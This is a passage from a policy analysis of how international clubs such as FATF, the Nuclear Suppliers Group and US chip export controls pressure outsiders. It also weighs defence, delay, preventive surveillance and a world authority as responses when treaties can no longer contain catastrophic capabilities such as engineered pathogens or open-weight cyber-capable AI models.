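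Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but a bank that deals with a listed country has to make more checks and may decide the business isn't worth the trouble. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. In a talk at UCLA, Morse explained that companies and individuals in listed countries face slower and more expensive payments. Member governments lose little by listing a country and so have little reason to stop, whereas most clubs have trouble keeping up enforcement.

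The cost to a listed country is hard to measure because the problems that get it listed may also scare off investors. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, started with 2,842 possible control variables. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find what predicted capital inflows and again to find what predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

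They found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval about 4.6 to 10.5). Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate covers the three quarters on either side of the listing, and it drops to 4.8 per cent when the window is one quarter each side. Grey-listed quarters made up just 0.7 per cent of the data, so a few cases had a large influence.

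Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used a similar method on a larger group of listed countries and found a much smaller effect. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP at the date of publication. The table adds four earlier results, by Morse, Collin, Balakina and Kudrle, as Kida and Paetzold report them.

| Study | Countries or data | Effect of listing |
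|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed | Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed | Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed | Bank inflows fell by 15–16% |
| Collin and colleagues | Payments between bank customers, 2004–2014 | Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments |
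| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 29 of them listed | No consistent effect on bank inflows |
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | Little systematic effect |

For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate implies a quarterly loss of $325 million to $650 million, and Kida and Paetzold's implies a quarterly loss of $1.9 billion. The lower estimate seems safer because it covers more listed countries and is consistent with the drop at the publication date.

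Even the lower range may be too high. Morse's result depends on the ten listed countries with complete data. When the sample includes all 47 listed countries and 88 that were never listed, the estimated fall is less than 3 per cent and could be zero. Banks may not learn much from the list, because they can buy detailed information about individual customers.

Some of the missing money may also have moved through unrecorded channels. Kida and Paetzold found that unrecorded flows rose slightly at the time of listing, but not enough to explain the whole fall. Lagarda and Verastegui's figures leave out cryptocurrency and informal transfers.

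Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. The prospect of lasting damage gives governments more reason to avoid being listed, but once listed, they have less to gain from reform. A club that wants outsiders to change should make its penalties easy to reverse.

### Laws without enforcement

The lists do seem to have changed laws. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. A Lawfare review of her book describes the process behind the lists as technocratic, and allies of the leading members aren't exempt. Turkey, a NATO member, has been on the grey list. The threat of listing may work even if the financial harm is small, as long as governments believe it is large.

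Some governments adopted the rules for their own reasons. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, considers two possible motives, protection against financial harm from money laundering and international pressure. *Mutual Interests*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes a study which found that Myanmar adopted the rules to serve domestic goals, not because other countries condemned it. Someone who judged the club by counting new laws would still credit it with Myanmar's reforms.

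Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. Researchers who posed as customers with deliberately suspicious details found that banks were often still willing to serve them. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or seize between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. They point out that these figures leave out the crimes that the rules deter, so the true benefit could be much larger, but nobody has measured it.

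A club against a dangerous capability could easily have the same result. A government under pressure can pass a law requiring laboratories to screen orders, then fail to check whether they do. Inspectors learn more by placing test orders than by reading statutes.

### The nuclear suppliers and India

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell certain nuclear items only to states that promised not to use them for explosives and allowed inspectors to check. In 1992 they added the condition that any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear powers open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including any it had built itself.

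India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons programme. Exclusion left its power stations short of uranium but didn't stop the weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998.

On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members gave way and adopted an exemption for India by consensus, working from an American draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). India's prime minister welcomed the end of his country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (Outlook India, *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*).

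*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell to India's inspected civilian nuclear programme, even though its military programme stays closed to inspectors. In return, India undertook to follow the group's export rules and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It had already begun the moratorium on its own, so this promise required nothing new.

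The members changed their rule more than India changed its behaviour, although supporters of the exemption could reasonably say that partial inspection was better than none, since India was not going to disarm. The campaign group WILPF (2008) accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. The group decided by consensus, so any of the six could have blocked the exemption. The consensus rule therefore protected the agreement only as long as at least one of them was willing to resist the group's most powerful member.

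The exemption made it harder to refuse other outsiders. China later agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China said an older contract covered the reactors. The group did tighten one rule in 2011, when it barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the treaty. India complained that this undercut the 2008 deal, The Hindu reported.

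The club's effect on other states is hard to isolate. Most states never seriously wanted the bomb, and some of those that did bought equipment from A.Q. Khan's network. The suppliers probably delayed several programmes. But their penalty against India mainly affected its electricity supply, and they dropped it after 34 years because they wanted to sell India reactors.

### Controls on advanced chips

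In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their exports of chipmaking machines the following year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how the US then extended its licensing rules to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting restricted goods through them.

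The American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American tools, so a factory in Taiwan may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

The policy has changed direction several times since then. The table draws on *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (Mondaq, 2025), *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (Hill, 2025), *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) and *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026).

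| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break American law |
| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule covering firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, as part of trade talks with China |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers |
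| November 2026 | Restricted the use of foreign data centres to serve Chinese companies, and required licences for certain chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

Export controls can sometimes work like an entry condition, when a buyer can get the goods by accepting inspection. The chip controls on China don't work this way, because no promise China made about how it trains or tests AI would end them. Their record is therefore better evidence about denying a country an input than about changing its government's behaviour.

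### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. American officials now say such rentals have been illegal since 2023. But they had previously advised that renting out computing power was not covered, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had asked Congress for new powers to control it. Companies could cite that history if they challenge the rule in court.

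The new rule applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies more processing power than about 760 H100s, as the rule measures it. On the earlier estimate, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 1,700 H100s for a hundred days, so 760 could have done it in just over seven months. The rule should therefore slow the largest Chinese projects, but a company willing to wait could still train a model that was nearly the best in the world a year ago.

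Smuggling is harder to assess. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. According to the study, these patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. But the patterns don't show where the chips were, and the developers could have used them in a rented data centre in Malaysia.

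### What the controls have done to China

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The best Chinese models trail American ones by some months, and the chip shortage plausibly explains part of that gap. The shortage also gave Chinese developers a reason to find methods that need less compute, which may have helped them catch up and then helped everyone who downloaded their models.

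Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) shows China's share of Nvidia's revenue falling from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024. Sales to China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same period, but sales elsewhere grew faster. In their first two years, the controls therefore limited the quality of the chips that China bought from Nvidia more than the amount it spent on them.

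China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C still lagged behind Nvidia's chips but was increasingly good enough for commercial use. It also says that American officials approved the H200 partly because they hoped sales would slow China's progress towards independence in chips.

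That plan needed China's cooperation. By May 2026, the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but they held off on buying after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). China was encouraging its companies to use domestic chips, and it reportedly feared that chips passing through the US for inspection might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

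Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but on 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, Financial Express reports. That is about four times the number needed under the Grok 4 estimate. China's government left them there, so it evidently fears dependence on the United States more than falling behind for a year or two.

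Tencent's president said that restricting the rental of chips abroad "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He has an interest in opposing the restrictions, but his reaction suggests that rented chips mattered to Tencent's plans.

### When outsiders give way

These clubs had very different means of pressure, and outsiders had very different ways to relieve it.

| Club | What enforcement costs the members | Where outsiders can turn instead | How an outsider can end the penalty |
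|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Little, because their companies sell the substitutes | Large countries can make CFCs themselves | Join, or comply without joining |
| FATF | Very little, because banks act on their own | Informal transfers and cryptocurrency | Fix the published weaknesses |
| Nuclear suppliers | Lost sales of reactors and fuel | Their own reactors, or smugglers | Open every nuclear facility to inspection |
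| Chip controls | Lost sales of chips and machines | Rented chips, smugglers, domestic chips | No stated way |

The ozone treaty and FATF did best at changing outsiders' behavior, or at least their laws. In both, enforcement was easy enough to sustain for decades, and governments knew what they had to do. A country could also switch refrigerants or pass a banking law without giving up anything it considered vital to its survival.

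The nuclear suppliers asked India for much more. They could make its electricity more expensive, but India's leaders valued a weapon more than cheaper electricity. Any club formed to restrict a catastrophic capability is likely to face at least one government in India's position.

A seller loses less by refusing some customers when others are waiting to buy. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a bank's forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that total revenue wouldn't suffer, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If that queue disappeared, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule, so a control that looks stable during a shortage may not last once supply exceeds demand.

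### When the outsider can form its own club

China can retaliate in ways that most outsiders cannot. When the United States extended its blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Each controlled supplies that the other could not quickly replace, so they bargained as equals.

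A great power can also supply other outsiders. In the earlier example, a club's refusal to sell raised the price of a capability from 5.5 to 8, so a state that valued it at 10 gave up only 2 by abstaining. If a rival power sold the same equipment for 6, the state would give up 4. The gain from staying outside the agreement would rise from 1 to 3, so the club would need a trade penalty three times as large to bring that state in. The penalty would also be harder to impose, because the state could trade more with the rival.

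China cannot yet do this with the most advanced chips, because its own companies want more than its factories can make. The American warning about Huawei's chips was an early attempt to stop foreign customers from relying on a Chinese supplier. The warning will have less effect as those chips improve, especially in countries newly subject to US licensing rules.

Two rival clubs could still restrain third countries if they attached the same condition to their sales. The United States and China could keep all their restrictions on each other and separately agree to sell large numbers of AI chips only to buyers that accept inspection. A government that disliked the American terms would then gain nothing by going to China. But each power would have to resist the temptation to win customers by inspecting less, and would need a way to check that the other did too.

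## Decide what to do when a treaty is no longer enough

Rival powers that attached the same condition to every chip they sold could restrain the buyers, but the condition would not reach anyone who already had what they needed. A treaty among states can no longer contain a capability when three things are true together:

1. Governments cannot identify the capable actors.
2. The capability no longer needs an input that only a few suppliers control.
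3. One defector is enough to cause the catastrophe.

A treaty can still work when only one or two of these conditions hold: there are too many possible attackers to watch, there are no suppliers to control, and a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. Governments don't know everyone who might misuse synthetic DNA, but they can regulate the suppliers. Nearly any state can build a centrifuge, but there are few enough states to watch. If a catastrophe would take hundreds of attackers, police may prevent it by catching most of them.

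The signs that a treaty is no longer enough usually appear gradually. Suppliers fill test orders for dangerous DNA, the compute needed for a capability falls below the level at which the treaty can be enforced, or a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would have been enough, and inspectors would have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

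A treaty that is no longer enough can still restrain the states that signed it and make them police their own people. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. Other measures have to deal with the remaining risk.

| Response | What it changes | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and resilience | The harm an attack does | Be in place before the capability spreads |
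| Delay | The date the capability arrives | Last until defences are ready |
| Changing motives | The number of people who would attack | Reach nearly all of them |
| Preventive policing | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Stop nearly every attempt |
| World authority | A state's right to refuse | Compel every state, including the strongest |

Changing people's motives is the least promising approach when many people are capable of causing a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there are a thousand such people, and the number needed for a catastrophe could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number prevents a catastrophe only if it would take more than 500 of them, which has a 10 per cent chance.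 Screening can do more in the first few years, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories have the skill.

### Defence and resilience

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that societies should adapt to advanced AI as well as restrict it, and they call the capacity to adapt *resilience*. Adaptation doesn't require anyone to find the attacker. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance as a defense against a biological threat.

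How much a defence helps depends on how many attacks it takes to cause the catastrophe. Suppose a new defence stops nine attacks in ten in the earlier case, where 10,000 independent actors each have a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given year.

| | Yearly risk without the defence | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attack is enough | over 99.9% | 63% |
| It takes ten | 54% | about 1 in 10 million |

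The defence that nearly removes one danger still leaves the other more likely than not. Defences that limit the harm from a successful attack can also turn the first kind of danger into the second. For example, if good masks and early detection stop a virus from spreading far, a single release no longer kills billions.

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its wide availability. During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would use it to help operators of power grids and other vital systems rework their security, put new defensive tools into common software, and plan for recovery. She suggests guarding against pandemics by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.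 She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

### Is the buffer long enough?

For cyberattacks, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so the buffer is about half a year. It may be closer to a year for attackers with only consumer hardware. The buffer is shorter if nobody notices the capability when it first appears.

| Defence | Time needed | Possible in six months? |
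|---|---|---|
| Updating a browser automatically | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Updating an organisation's ordinary computers | Weeks or months | Often |
| Replacing old hospital or factory equipment | Years | No |
| Getting a first vaccine against a new virus approved | About 11 months for COVID-19 | No |
| Handing out masks from a stockpile | Days or weeks | Yes, if the stockpile exists |

Apart from the vaccine figure, these times are rough judgements. The vaccine figure runs from the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 to the first Western approval that December, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. Even a quick software fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, yet the attack still disrupted British hospitals.

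The open-weight lag is a poor measure of how long defenders have to prepare for pathogens, because a person with a capable model still needs laboratory skills, which adds time. But that period may already have begun. In 2025, Toner considered it already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, and argued that work on defences should begin. The later laboratory trial found no clear benefit from that year's models, which suggests that defenders still had some time.

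Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for longer, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. Forecasting matters most for defences that take a long time to put in place. If hospitals need three years to replace their equipment and the buffer is six months, they have to start two and a half years before any model has the capability.

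She warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Delay and what it costs

Governments and developers can also slow a dangerous technology while speeding up protections against it. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bomb material easier to produce. He would encourage work on detecting outbreaks and hidden weapons programmes.

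Delaying a useful technology means going without its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical technology would save 100,000 lives a year but could also be used to kill a billion people. If defences will be ready in two years, waiting for them means that 200,000 people die whom the technology would have saved.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without defences | Expected deaths from not waiting | Is the delay worthwhile? |
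|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | It breaks even |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 | No |

Published guesses at how often a capable person would attack differ by a factor of a hundred, enough to move a capability from one row to the next. If nobody builds the defences during the delay, the same risk begins two years later, and giving up the benefits will have achieved very little.

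A leader that stops alone gains time only until its followers catch up. Bostrom still thinks gaining a month can matter if the risk continues until defences are ready. But delay cannot solve the problem if attack always remains easier than defence.

### Preventive policing

Bostrom argues that defence and delay protect against only some dangers. His general solution uses preventive policing to stop small groups and stronger global governance to make states cooperate.

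Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates the extreme with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

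Errors may be harder to accept than the cost. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world has 8,000 of them. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce eight million false alarms, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. A system that caught 99 per cent of the plotters would still miss 80, which is far too many if a single plotter can cause a catastrophe.

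Governments could start with less intrusive policing, such as checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous pathogens, tracking specialised equipment, and protecting whistleblowers. Bostrom suggests this approach, though he warns that such partial measures cover only some dangers and may not last.

Bostrom also worries that a dangerous discovery could spread within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could therefore build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. But he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for any government that chose to abuse it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need. We don't know whether these safeguards would last through a crisis.

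### What a world authority would add

A world authority could overrule a state that refused to disarm or to police its territory, but it would still need surveillance to find out what five people were doing in a rented building. Existing states could carry out that surveillance without a world authority, and Bostrom notes that their capacity for it is growing much faster than global governance.

A hypothetical example separates the two contributions. Suppose 10,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. Every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it, and 5 per cent of the groups live in states that refuse to police them. With no policing anywhere, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 63 per cent.

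| | Police stop half of attempts | Police stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Willing states act alone | 41% | 5.8% |
| A world authority compels the rest | 39% | 1.0% |

Forcing the last few states to join cuts the remaining risk by more than four-fifths if the police are excellent, because most of it then comes from those states, but hardly changes the risk if the police are mediocre. The benefit is larger still if plotters can move to states that refuse to join. If half the groups were in such states, the yearly risk would be 40 per cent even with excellent police elsewhere.

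The main advantage of a world authority against small groups is therefore that it could reach unwilling states. A club of states may be able to do this less drastically, through aid and trade pressure. Great powers may also find it easier to cooperate against small groups than on their own weapons. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a long-running dialogue explore whether their countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by private groups.

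A world authority would add much more where states themselves are the danger. Bostrom notes that the nuclear powers lived for decades with a risk they all recognised, and spent over $10 trillion on the arms race, without agreeing to disarm. An authority able to enforce disarmament could end that standoff, whereas domestic surveillance could not. Bostrom thinks such surveillance might make wars between states worse by giving governments more control over their people.

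An authority could also act faster than a conference that needs everyone's consent. In Bostrom's argument, it could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency, and need not be a democratic world state. That makes it more important who controls the authority.

### The danger of permanent misrule

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could become a tyranny that nobody can remove. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because later leaders gave up the system. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan argued that a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from more successful free neighbours or fall behind them, and that what those leaders learn weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no outside rivals to defeat it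 or to make its future leaders doubt the system.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad. Bostrom shares much of this concern and warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

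In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years, and lasting at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He admitted that this was guesswork and that he had never lost sleep over it. But the figure also covers futures in which nobody creates a world government. If the chance of a world government were 20 per cent, and that were the only route to lasting global totalitarianism, the chance of such totalitarianism given a world government would be 25 per cent.

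Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the size of the danger it would remove. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to 63 per cent over a century, so a person might reasonably accept a serious risk of tyranny to end it. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000, the total over a century is only 1 per cent, and the risk of tyranny looks worse than the danger it would remove. People will also disagree about how to compare a thousand years of oppression with billions of deaths.

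One reply to Caplan is that the authority could be limited to a few extreme dangers, with no power over taxes, religion or speech. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the most serious disputes between states. But it is hard to see what would hold an institution to those limits if it were strong enough to overrule the United States or China.

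Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. It could, but only if the careful project kept its safeguards when the panic came. Even without a world authority, the same cameras can be abused to help an existing dictatorship stay in power.

### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says he has yet to see data showing it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend and noted that an AK-47 is about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon.

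The lack of a trend in past weapons is a good reason not to build a worldwide surveillance system on a hunch. It is less reassuring about new kinds of weapons, because a single discovery could break the pattern. The $168 AI attack on a simulated network suggests that capability is getting cheaper, but it isn't evidence of actual damage.

Hanson also worries about making policy for extreme and unlikely cases, because someone can usually tell an equally extreme story for the other side. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he lists ordinary problems with governing on a larger scale. More varied populations find it harder to agree, and officials without outside competitors can put their effort into internal quarrels and protecting their positions. He adds that old software, laws and empires tend to become rigid and decay, and that a world government might do the same.

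This fits awkwardly with Caplan's fear, since a government that decays is less likely to last a thousand years. Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, suggests a way to reconcile them. He expects a world government of any present kind to be too incompetent to survive long, but a much better form could survive and would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. An incompetent authority might also fail to prevent the catastrophe after states had given up their own means of doing so.

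These objections are strongest against a permanent authority with broad powers. They are much weaker against compulsory DNA screening or a stockpile of masks, which a government can abandon if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared.

### Four cases

In the table, entries in italics are judgements. The others restate evidence or arithmetic from earlier in the assessment.

| | State nuclear arsenals | Frontier AI training | Cyber capability in open-weight models | Engineered pathogens |
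|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 9 armed states; 21 others have had the plants but never built weapons | A few developers, mostly in two states | *Thousands, once the weights are public* | Nobody has counted them |
| Can governments identify them? | Yes | Yes, at sites above about 10 megawatts | *No* | *Only some* |
| Remaining chokepoint | Fissile material | Advanced chips | *None that prevents small attacks* | DNA suppliers, with gaps |
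| Defectors needed for catastrophe | *One or two large states* | *Unknown, possibly one* | *Probably many* | One, if the pathogen spreads well enough |
| What a treaty can still do | *Limit arsenals and allow inspections* | *Limit training for a few years* | *Delay the release of new models* | *Make screening compulsory everywhere* |
| Most useful addition | *Deterrence and crisis communication* | *Delay while safety research continues* | *Faster patching and recovery* | *Stockpiles, detection and staff checks* |
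| What a world authority would add | *A great deal, if states would accept it* | *A great deal, if two states cannot agree* | *Little* | *Policing in states that refuse* |

Nuclear arsenals don't show the signs of treaty failure, even though treaties have left thousands of warheads in place. The owners are known and weapons material is scarce. The warheads remain because their owners refuse to disarm, and those same states would have to create a world authority.

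A treaty could still cover frontier AI training, but perhaps only for a few years after a capability appears. Resilience is a weaker substitute here than in the other cases. Toner applies her argument to people who misuse AI and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. If the danger is loss of control, states would need to reach an agreement while the necessary computing sites are still large enough to find.

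The time to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model with cyber capabilities is before its weights are published. Afterwards, enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private computers for files that anyone can copy. That would be very intrusive and would achieve little against a threat that defenders can often reduce by repairing software. This judgement would change if one attack could disable systems that millions of people need to survive.

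Engineered pathogens come closest to showing all three signs, though lack of skill and screening by DNA suppliers still restrain many people. Governments therefore have reason to close the gaps in screening while it still works and to build defences that don't depend on it. Masks, clean indoor air and early detection would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted even if very few people turned out to be willing to release a pathogen.
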